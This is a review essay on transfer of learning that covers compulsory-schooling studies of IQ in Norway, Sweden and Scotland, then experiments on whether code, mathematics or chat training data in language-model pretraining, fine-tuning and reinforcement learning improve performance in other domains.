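Brinch and Galloway (2012), in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, studied a reform that raised compulsory schooling in Norway from seven years to nine, mainly affecting pupils aged 14 to 16. Municipalities introduced it at different times between 1955 and 1972. At about 19, nearly all men took a military test of arithmetic, word similarities and figures. For 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958, Brinch and Galloway compared the change in scores in municipalities that had just introduced the reform with the change over the same years in municipalities that had not. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between municipalities and of the general rise in scores at the time.

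The reform raised the average score by 0.603 IQ points and average schooling by 0.163 years. Both figures are small because most boys would have stayed at school anyway. Dividing the first by the second gives a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of schooling. For example, if 16 boys in 100 each stayed a year longer and gained 3.7 points, the average for all 100 would rise by about 0.6.

Simply comparing men with more and less schooling, after adjusting for municipality and year of birth, gives 5.1 points. This is higher than the 3.7-point estimate, as one would expect if abler boys stayed in school longer, but the interval around that estimate runs from 1.9 to 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance.

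Brinch and Galloway also repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened two years earlier or later than it did. The false dates produced changes of −0.41 and −0.03 points, neither statistically significant, while the true dates produced 0.90 and 0.70 in comparable samples. The municipalities were therefore unlikely to have been following different trends already.

However, the reform also standardised the curriculum. Boys who would have had nine years of school anyway may have received different lessons, and the 3.7 figure includes any resulting gain as if it came from the extra time. The 0.60 figure is safer because it measures the effect of the whole reform. Brinch and Galloway did not have separate scores on the three parts of the test for all the men, so they could not tell whether the reform had improved all three or mostly arithmetic.

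### Knowledge and reasoning in Sweden

In *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills*, Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth (2012) used the test dates that the Swedish army assigned to young men, usually within a few months of their 18th birthday. The date depended on a man's birthday, his parish and, at some offices, when he expected to finish school. Among men who were alike in these respects, the date was effectively random, so some had had more days of school than others when they took the tests. Because school days are unevenly spread over the year, the researchers could separate the effect of school from the effect of getting older.

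The sample was 128,617 men in academic secondary programmes. Ten extra days of school raised scores on the two tests that draw on knowledge, synonyms and technical problems, by 1.1% and 0.8% of a standard deviation. Over a 180-day school year, that would be about 3 and 2 IQ points. Extra school days did not improve scores on the other two tests, logic and imagining how a flat piece of metal would fold, although these scores rose slightly with age. Carlsson, Dahl and colleagues (2015) report the same pattern in the journal version.

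Carlsson and colleagues provide the best evidence that schooling adds knowledge without improving reasoning, at least at 18. But they compared school days with holidays for people who were still pupils. If school improves reasoning slowly, and the improvement continues through the summer, they would have attributed that improvement to age. They also acknowledge that their estimates for reasoning are imprecise.

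Studies of younger people suggest otherwise. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, analysed 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory and reasoning as well as knowledge. In Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's meta-analysis, changes in schooling laws raised scores by 2.3 points on tests that need no outside knowledge and by 1.0 point on tests of knowledge, though the difference could be due to chance.

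Those categories are loose, though. Of the 86 results from the cutoff studies, the meta-analysis classed 67 as needing no outside knowledge, 16 as tests of knowledge and 3 as a mixture. It also classed 38 of the 86 as tests of school subjects, so at least 19 of those 38 must be among the 67. A gain in arithmetic may therefore count as a gain in reasoning.

### General ability or separate skills

If schooling raised the general factor, g, a test with a g loading of 0.8 should gain twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4. If the test with the lower loading gained more, something other than g would have to be involved.

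Ritchie and colleagues looked for this pattern in the ten tests the Scots took at about age 70. They compared three statistical models, each controlling for test scores at age 11. In Model A, schooling affects scores on the ten tests only through g. In Model B, it affects g and also has direct effects on particular tests. In Model C, it has only direct effects. Model C fitted best, with schooling directly affecting scores on seven of the ten tests.

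The published correlations show why. The gains in the table are for people with the same score at age 11. Each test's average correlation with the other nine is a rough stand-in for its loading on g.

| Test at about 70 | Average correlation with other tests | IQ points per extra year of school |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering a story | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| Completing patterns | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| Remembering word pairs | 0.29 | 1.4 |
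| Finding symbols quickly | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| Reordering letters and numbers | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 0.36 | 0.5 |

Three of these tests have the same average correlation with the other tests, so a rise in g should have improved them about equally, but their gains range from 1.0 to 1.9. Story memory gained the most, although it correlates less with the others. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.4, so any one difference could be chance. Model C's advantage comes from all ten tests together.

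That advantage was clear in the main analysis but almost disappeared against Model B when the researchers adjusted each test separately for the score at 11. A model with a path from schooling to g and direct paths to nine tests fits exactly as well as a model with direct paths to all ten, because the direct paths can account for any difference. The data are therefore evidence against a uniform rise in g, but they don't rule out a small rise in g combined with separate changes in particular skills.

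On the other hand, a single test at 11 leaves some differences in ability unmeasured. Since abler children stayed in school longer, these differences should make schooling appear to raise g, but Model C fit the data best despite this bias.

Ritchie and colleagues conclude that schooling raises test scores without far transfer to general ability. They cite a study by Finn and colleagues (2014) in which better schools raised pupils' scores in mathematics and English but not in processing speed, working memory or reasoning.

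Pupils may still have gained more than they were taught. Completing abstract patterns is hardly a school subject, yet scores on it rose nearly as much as scores on remembering a story. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a review, suggests that knowledge can improve reasoning by giving people better strategies, and that school may demand more memory and reasoning than work or unemployment would. Such gains would be transfer even if they didn't appear on all ten tests. Mutualism, in which there is no separate g to raise, also predicts limited gains like these.

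Following children through school might help show whether schooling builds separate skills or improves reasoning in general. According to *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (2025), investment theory predicts that specific abilities will account for more of the variation in children's test scores once formal schooling begins. Such a change would suggest that school builds separate skills. But it would not rule out a general improvement, because if every pupil's reasoning improved by the same amount, the differences between children would not change.

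### Whether the gains last

In the studies that adjusted for an earlier test, the estimated gain per year of schooling was 2.2 IQ points for people tested at 18 and 0.5 for those tested at 83. This difference comes from comparing separate studies, so it may reflect differences between generations as well as fading. The studies of schooling laws showed no decline, with estimates of 1.7 points at 18 and 2.4 at 71. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cutoff study that followed children into adulthood, so that design cannot show how much of the 5.2-point gain lasts into adulthood.

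The most striking example of a lasting gain comes from England, where the school-leaving age rose from 14 to 15 in 1947. Banks and Mazzonna (2012) found that men affected by the change scored about half a standard deviation higher at around age 70 on tests of memory and executive function (planning and controlling one's own thinking), and that women gained less. The men's gain equals about 7.5 IQ points for one extra year of school, more than three times the average for studies of this kind, so the estimate is probably too high.

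Even so, gains from schooling seem to last longer than gains from preschool programmes, which tend to fade by early adulthood. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that people with more schooling get more complex jobs, which help to maintain their skills. In the mutualism model, a temporary boost fades unless there is also a change in a limit on growth or in how much abilities strengthen one another. Decades of demanding work might produce such a change. If so, part of the gain measured at age 70 came from people's jobs.

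### Transfer or direct teaching

Schooling is a strong candidate for broad transfer because it covers so much, but that breadth also makes its effects hard to interpret. A year of school changes what pupils know, how used they are to sitting tests, and how well they concentrate, all at once. Suppose a school teaches vocabulary, arithmetic, logical puzzles and map reading, and each course improves only its own skill. On a test with a section on each, every section score rises, just as it would if vocabulary lessons had improved all four skills.

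To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change one subject and leave the others unchanged, then test skills that no lesson had covered. Lehman and colleagues came closest by comparing graduate students in different subjects. Chemistry students did not make the gains in statistical reasoning that psychology students did. This result favours direct teaching, or at least transfer limited to what a subject makes people practise, but the students had chosen their own subjects. A reform that adds a whole year of school can't provide this test, however many people it affects.

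## Pretraining experiments: whether one kind of data helps with another

A researcher who trains language models from scratch can vary one kind of training data at a time. For example, she can pretrain one model on ordinary text and another of the same size on a mixture of text and code, then test both on everyday reasoning. If the second model does better, learning code has probably helped with a skill that code doesn't directly teach.

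The comparison depends on whether the code replaces some of the text or is added to it. Suppose one model reads 132 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of text. A second model that reads 66 billion tokens of text and 66 billion of code may do worse in history simply because it has read half as much history. If it instead reads all 132 billion tokens of text and another 132 billion of code, it may do better because it has had twice as much training. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested both approaches. For the second, they also trained models on 264 billion tokens of text alone, which serve the same purpose as an active control group.

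### Multitask learning

The idea that one kind of training data might help with another is older than language models. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained networks on several related tasks in parallel, using a shared set of internal features. In one example, a network estimated pneumonia patients' risk of dying more accurately when it was also trained to predict their laboratory test results, probably because this led it to develop features for how ill a patient was.

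In 2020 Trevor Standley and colleagues found that training a network on two tasks together can also do harm. They paired computer vision tasks, such as judging distance and finding edges, and for many pairs the network did worse than separate networks trained on one task each. Learning which way surfaces face tended to help with the other tasks, but learning those tasks tended to make the network worse at judging surface direction.

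### How much data pretraining is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this kind of help in units of data. They pretrained models on English text and then fine-tuned them on programs in the language Python. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone, and worked out how much extra Python those models needed to predict new Python code equally well. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

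D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T, the effective data transferred, is the number of extra characters of Python that would have helped the model as much as the pretraining did. D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, and N is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position. The exponents α and β set how quickly the benefit grows with the fine-tuning data and with model size, and k sets its overall level. For transfer from English text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

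For a model with a billion weights that has seen a million characters of Python, D_T is 19,000 × 1,000,000^0.18 × 1,000,000,000^0.38. That is about 19,000 × 12 × 2,630, or 600 million characters. The model therefore predicts Python as well as if it had seen about 601 million characters of it.

Hernandez and colleagues also tried pretraining on half text and half code in other programming languages. This raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096, while β stayed the same. The table shows the formula's results for a model with a billion weights.

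| Python in fine-tuning | Value of pretraining on text | Value of pretraining on text and other code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million characters | 600 million | 2.1 billion |
| 10 million characters | 910 million | 2.6 billion |

Including other programming languages in the pretraining data makes it worth about three times as much Python data, as one would expect if related tasks share more. But the benefit is small for the amount of text used. The English text was 24 billion characters long, so in the first row the model was trained on about 40 characters of English for a benefit equal to one character of Python. That makes sense only if Python is scarce or the model needs to be trained on English anyway.

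Pretraining hurt the smallest models, with about a million weights, once they had more than 100 million characters of Python to train on. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if pretraining had set the weights too firmly to change, but they didn't investigate whether other training settings would have prevented it.

Later studies also find that transfer follows regular curves, but they use different equations. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a term for the amount of pretraining, which the 2021 formula lacks. If p is the amount of pretraining and f the amount of fine-tuning data, the model's error is (G + A/p^a)/f^b + E, where the other letters are constants. More pretraining shrinks A/p^a but doesn't change G. Solving for effective data shows that pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by a factor that has a ceiling and doesn't depend on the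 amount of fine-tuning data. In the 2021 formula, that factor falls as the fine-tuning data grows, from about 600 in the first row of the table to 91 in the second.

Other researchers have given each pair of fields its own coefficient. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual models, fits a separate weight for how much each language helps the target language, and *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) does the same for types of medical scan. A coefficient for English and Python is therefore a poor guide to mathematics and law. In the language model experiments of *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026), the benefit also depended on the optimisation method used in the second stage. All these laws predict a model's error on the target data, but a model can get better at predicting Python without writing more programs that work.

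### Whether code improves reasoning in ordinary language

Many developers believe that code makes language models better at reasoning in general, but some of the early evidence came from unequal comparisons. Petty and colleagues point out that in one comparison, the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the models without it on about 26.5 billion.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, controlled for this. They trained six models, each with 470 million weights, on 200 billion tokens with different shares of code. Compared with training on no code, training on 25% code raised natural-language reasoning scores by 3.4% and lowered world-knowledge scores by 3.4%. Training on only code lowered reasoning scores by 18.3% and knowledge scores by 86%. These are relative changes, so a 3.4% gain would raise a score of 50 to 51.7.

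The order of training seemed to matter more than the share of code. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Aryabumi and colleagues call code "a critical building block for generalization far beyond coding tasks".

Petty and colleagues found more mixed results. They trained five models, each with 374 million weights, on each data mixture to distinguish real effects from chance. More code improved performance on arithmetic and on translating sentences into a formal notation, but often harmed it on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or facts.

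*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports a similar split in models with a billion weights, trained on data that was 25%, 35% or 45% code. Across nine mixtures, the share of code correlated at −0.94 with scores on HellaSwag, which tests predicting what happens next in an everyday scene, and at −0.77 with scores on PIQA, which tests practical physical knowledge. It correlated at +0.51 with scores on SIQA, which tests understanding of social situations. With only nine mixtures, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gain.

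Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that earlier gains came partly from a loose definition of code. Aryabumi and colleagues had counted Markdown and HTML files as code, though these often contain a lot of ordinary prose. Zhao and colleagues separated standalone programs from documents that mix code with explanation. In one run, they removed only the programs from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and replaced them with more of everything else. In another, they removed the mathematics instead. The table shows the scores of their models with 5 billion weights.

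| Test | All data | Without programs | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 38.0 | 45.4 | 11.6 |
| OlympiadBench (harder competition problems) | 15.6 | 12.9 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 64.6 | 63.1 | 44.3 |
| HumanEval (writing Python) | 48.8 | 25.0 | 49.4 |
| MultiPL-E (writing in several languages) | 28.8 | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| CruxEval (predicting what code does) | 35.9 | 28.1 | 34.9 |
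| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 61.6 | 62.8 | 63.0 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 52.0 | 53.8 | 52.3 |

Each kind of data greatly improved scores in its own subject. Programs added 24 points on HumanEval, and mathematics added 26 on MATH500. The effects on other subjects were mostly small and sometimes negative. Programs lowered the MATH500 score by 7.4 points, and mathematics made almost no difference to HumanEval. The clearest gain across subjects was on MultiPL-E, where mathematics added 10.8 points, but this gain did not appear in the billion-parameter models.

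Zhao and colleagues conclude that pure code competes with difficult mathematics, but their results differ between models. Adding programs lowered the OlympiadBench score by 47% in their main model, which uses only part of its network for each token, but raised it in the 1-billion-parameter and 5-billion-parameter models. Adding mathematics lowered the main model's CruxEval score by 17% but slightly raised the scores of the other two. A difference of a few points between two training runs can easily be due to chance.

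They also looked for data that would help more than code. Keeping the total amount of mathematics the same, they replaced some of it with solutions set out in explicit steps. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.6%, although scores on GSM8K fell by 6.3%, and programming scores hardly changed. This suggests that worked reasoning helps mathematics more than code does. But the new material was also mathematics, so the gain isn't evidence of transfer from another subject.

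Fine-tuning studies don't settle the question either. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared fine-tuning on code, on ordinary language and on an equal mixture of the two, using 14 pretrained models. Code or the mixture gave the best result on 64% of language tasks, but if all three were equally good, one of those two would come out best about 67% of the time.

Data that is easy to learn from may not help with much else. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied only 30% of the pretraining data and measured performance on 27 tasks. More exposure to a task's own data made a detectable difference for 14 of them, but the kinds of task that models learned most readily weren't necessarily the ones that helped most with writing code.

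### Hidden overlap between training and test data

Code datasets can contain mathematics puzzles with worked solutions in the comments, and English datasets can contain Python. Apparent far transfer may therefore be ordinary learning from similar examples.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether stray Python in the English text explained the benefit. Before any fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on Python equal to 0.3% of the English text. The researchers then added that much Python to the text. The effective amount of Python increased by a factor of 4.5, whereas it would have only doubled if stray Python had explained the whole benefit. They concluded that most of the benefit was real transfer from English.

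Overlap is harder to find when the wording differs. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for semantic duplicates, training examples that teach the solution to a test question without repeating its words. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained such a function with different variable names. They searched 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a model with published training data, and all its later training data. They found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Developers' usual filters, applied together, removed only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates and 11% of the CodeForces ones.

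To see how much such examples matter, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves, including the half with no rewritten versions in the training data. On a different set of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 29%. The improvement on MuSR did not carry over to these puzzles, although they were so hard for the model (guessing would give 24%) that they might not have revealed a broader improvement.

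Three models also gained 10 to 11 points on unseen MuSR questions with a much lower dose of duplicates, a dose the researchers consider realistic. But they based it on the duplicate rate for MBPP, whose simple programs are common everywhere, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched.

In the other tests, rewritten questions from a set of logic puzzles didn't help, but rewritten MBPP questions raised accuracy on unseen MBPP questions by 7 points and on HumanEval, a separate programming test, by 12. So learning from duplicates can also improve results on another test, at least one in the same field.

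Another approach is to trace a model's answers back to its training data. In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which of 5 million pretraining documents had most influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics problems, they usually didn't contain the answer but often showed how to solve problems of the same type, sometimes in code. This looks more like transferring a procedure than recalling an answer, though only between problems of one type.

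Researchers can avoid hidden overlap by inventing the facts. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), models learned relationships between made-up people and then had to follow a chain of two to four relationships, such as finding the boss of someone's neighbour. The training data mixed plain statements of the facts with worked examples of such chains. Some facts appeared only as plain statements, and the hardest test questions needed at least one of those. Models trained on a mixture did better on these questions than models trained on either kind of data alone. They had therefore applied a procedure from the examples to facts that the examples never used. This was near transfer, because the test questions had the same form as the worked examples.

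## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one domain, tested in others

Most experiments on transfer in language models start with a model that someone else has pretrained, because pretraining is the most expensive stage. Researchers train the model further on a single subject, usually mathematics, and test it on other subjects. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reinforcement learning on mathematics improved other abilities, while supervised fine-tuning on the same problems damaged many of them. Later experiments suggest that both effects are less general than they first appeared.

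### The Transferability Index

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first audited more than 20 public models that developers had trained further to reason. They compared each model with the one it was trained from, using three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

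To compare the models, they defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the starting score. The index for a group of tests is:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the group) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

An index of 50 means scores on the other tests rose half as much as mathematics scores in relative terms, and a negative index means they fell. In the published results, all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning had a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one.

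However, seven of the nine fine-tuned models had started as chat models, which already followed instructions well and could lose some of that ability. All six reinforcement learning models had started as base models, which have had little or no training beyond pretraining. To compare the methods from the same starting point, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions, but only those with the right final answer. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

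| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
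| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies got much better at mathematics, science and planning. The reinforcement learning copy also improved at programming, and it held or raised its scores on the last four tests, where the fine-tuned copy did far worse than before.

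For the reinforcement learning copy, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests average 175.9%. On the last four tests in the table, they are 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, which average 51.6%. The index is therefore 100 × 51.6 / 175.9, or 29.3. Nearly all of the index comes from CoQA, where the starting score was so low that a rise of 18 points is a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

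Dividing by the mathematics gain also makes the index extreme when that gain is small. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on solutions that the larger model had written without its usual long deliberation. This copy lost an average of 45% on the last four tests, compared with 65% for the other fine-tuned copy, but its index was −250 rather than −41 because its mathematics scores had hardly risen.

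The fine-tuned copy's drop to 2.3% on HaluEval is also odd, because most of the questions are yes-or-no and guessing would score about 50%. The low score suggests that the copy usually failed to give an answer the marking program recognised. That failure matters to a user who needs a plain yes or no, but fine-tuning may not have reduced the model's knowledge.

An analysis of the copies' wording supports the same conclusion. Huan and colleagues had both copies write a resignation email. The fine-tuned copy favoured a different word from the base model at 158 places, often one like "Wait" or "Alternatively", while the reinforcement learning copy did so at only 14. The fine-tuned copy had apparently learned to write out deliberation even when the task didn't need it.

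Reinforcement learning probably changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does because the model learns from its own attempts. Supervised fine-tuning pushes it towards another model's text, including habits of style unrelated to mathematics. Howard Chen and colleagues (2026) also identify learning from its own output as a major reason a model forgets less under reinforcement learning.

### The same mathematics problems, two models

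Cheng and colleagues, who proposed the strategy-selection model, repeated the experiment in October 2026 with the same Qwen model and almost the same problems. They also ran it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already had chat training. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
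|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| GPQA | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
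| ToolUse (using software tools) | Not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

The planning test, ACPBench, is the most revealing. Both teams' trained Qwen models scored about 66, but the same untrained model scored 10.7 in Huan and colleagues' evaluation and 54.3 in the other team's. The difference must come from how the teams prompted the model and marked its answers. With the higher starting score, Huan and colleagues' 55-point gain would shrink by about four-fifths. The apparent gain in planning from mathematics training was therefore largely the model learning to present its answers properly.

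The Qwen and Gemma models' scores changed in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, although a couple of those differences are too small to mean much. Gemma's mathematics scores also rose only slightly, so it had less improvement to transfer. Still, nobody could have predicted from the training data alone that training on the same problems would make one model worse at using tools and the other better.

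Reinforcement learning did not prevent forgetting either. Both models scored somewhat lower on IFEval and HaluEval. They also became less reliable at judging when to refuse a request, a decline that reasoning tests alone would not have revealed. On one of the two refusal tests, Qwen's score fell from 74.0 to 66.3.

Supervised fine-tuning again did more damage than reinforcement learning. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen on 10 of them. Both scored zero on HaluEval, which again looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a loss of knowledge. But fine-tuning raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 to 63.0, compared with 33.1 for reinforcement learning, and it also did better on GPQA. The solutions used for fine-tuning came from a larger Qwen model, which Cheng and colleagues think is why they suited Qwen better than Gemma.

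### Which fields benefit

Both of these teams trained on mathematics and looked for gains elsewhere. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also examined how training in other fields affects mathematics. The team built GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. For each field, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a Qwen2.5 base model on 3,000 problems, with both 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight models.

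Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training in other fields, but scores on logic, simulation and table problems rose appreciably only after training on problems of the same kind. Cheng, Hao and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining data, which contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science. They argue that almost any reinforcement learning can bring out abilities the model already has in those fields, but that the model still has to learn the skills the other problems require.

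Difficulty could explain part of this pattern. Within mathematics and code, training in other fields raised scores on easy tests much more than on hard ones. Some of the logic tests were very hard for these models. Even after training on the full collection, the 7-billion-weight model solved only about 3% of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require finding the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. A field may therefore seem to need its own data partly because its tests are too hard to show a small gain.

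Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. If random rewards can raise a model's score, a higher score after training on logic puzzles doesn't show that the puzzles helped. Researchers would need to compare the model with a copy trained for just as long with random rewards, which would serve as an active control group.

The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller model on all their mathematics problems and another on only the harder ones. The second copy scored higher on AIME (21.7 versus 15.8) but lower on HumanEval, a test of simple programming (73.1 versus 82.3). Its HumanEval accuracy fell sharply after about 100 training steps. A developer aiming for a high mathematics score could easily cause such harm without noticing.

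GURU has no law and hardly any medicine or finance. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) included these fields in a set of 16 tests grouped into mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy reasoning. They first compared 18 public models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 in the others.

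The 18 models varied widely around those averages. Eight got worse even in the fields they were trained in, so their training hadn't worked well. Outside their fields, three models lost more than 20 points each, while the other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points. The claim that reinforcement learning typically harms other fields therefore depends on those three models. There is stronger evidence that it helps other fields less than the trained one.

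Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with a small model of 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to reason at length. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, using 40,000 problems for each.

- The mathematics copy got better at mathematics and code but worse at knowledge-heavy tests.
- The code copy got better at code and worse at knowledge-heavy tests.
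- The knowledge copy got better at mathematics and worse at knowledge-heavy tests, the very field it had trained on.

They suggest that the looser reasoning needed in law or medicine contains the stricter kind needed in mathematics, so gains transfer from the looser kind to the stricter. That explanation is hard to accept because the training didn't improve the looser reasoning. This is also a Qwen model, so its mathematics score may be easy to raise.

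After the same mathematics training, a Llama model, made by Meta, gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in the other fields combined. The Qwen model had gained 3.1 and lost 1.8. The change in mathematics exceeded the change in the other fields by about 5 points for both models, but only the Llama model improved in the other fields.

These results and those of Huan and colleagues may conflict less than they seem to. A base model has a lot to gain from learning to answer questions properly, and training in any subject can teach it that. The model that Hu and colleagues used already knew how, so its gains were closer to the effect of mathematics itself, and little of that effect carried over to law or medicine.

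### Training on conversation

Developers cannot use a program to mark a wedding speech as they would a mathematics answer, so they score it with a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Mathematics training and conversation training therefore usually differ in both the questions and the reward, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes any transfer.

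*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, first posted in May 2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. The researchers trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects, or ordinary chat, with rewards from either an automatic check or a reward model. The conversation score in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which another language model, acting as judge, preferred the copy's response to a fixed baseline model's, adjusted for response length.

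| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Automatic check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Automatic check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

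Chat training improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model had no correct answers to compare responses with. Mathematics training kept a small lead only on the hardest problems, from AIME. The chat prompts cover many subjects, and a reward model that has learned what people prefer has probably also learned something about which answers are right. Some of the apparent transfer from conversation to mathematics may therefore be indirect mathematics training.

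Yin and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned to format their answers. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare from the start, which rules out formatting as the main explanation for the mathematics gains. They didn't do the same analysis for programming. On HumanEval, the untrained 8-billion-weight version of the model scored only 32.9, well below the smaller version's 58.5, but it scored between 85 and 90 after training of any kind. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be so much worse at programming, so a lot of that rise probably came from giving answers in a format the test could use.

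For conversation, by contrast, training with an automatic check helped only up to a point. Mathematics training of this kind raised the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9, even though the problems involved no conversation. Another model, trained with an automatic check on 46 times as many questions from the web, reached only 30.3. Higher scores required a reward model, which helped most when the prompts left room for better and worse ways of answering. Switching to the reward model added 4 points on mathematics prompts and 13 on web questions.

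This result bears on the public dispute over whether progress on checkable tasks also improves performance on other tasks, since here it did, but only up to a point. The remaining gap between mathematics training and chat training depends on the judge. With one of Google's Gemini models as judge, mathematics training scored 8.9 and chat training 21.9, a difference of 13 points instead of 31. Reward models and judges may also share biases that people don't have, which would inflate the score of any model trained on a reward model.

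### Whether training creates ability or elicits it

Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the model's MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, more than half of the gain from 5,000 prompts. The training probably brought out ability the model already had rather than teaching it much new mathematics. Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving the model many attempts at each problem.

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%.

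Pass@1 and Pass@1024 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 25.5%, and its Pass@1024 is nearly 100% because it is almost certain to solve both problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training then raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers its rate on the second to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but Pass@1024 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

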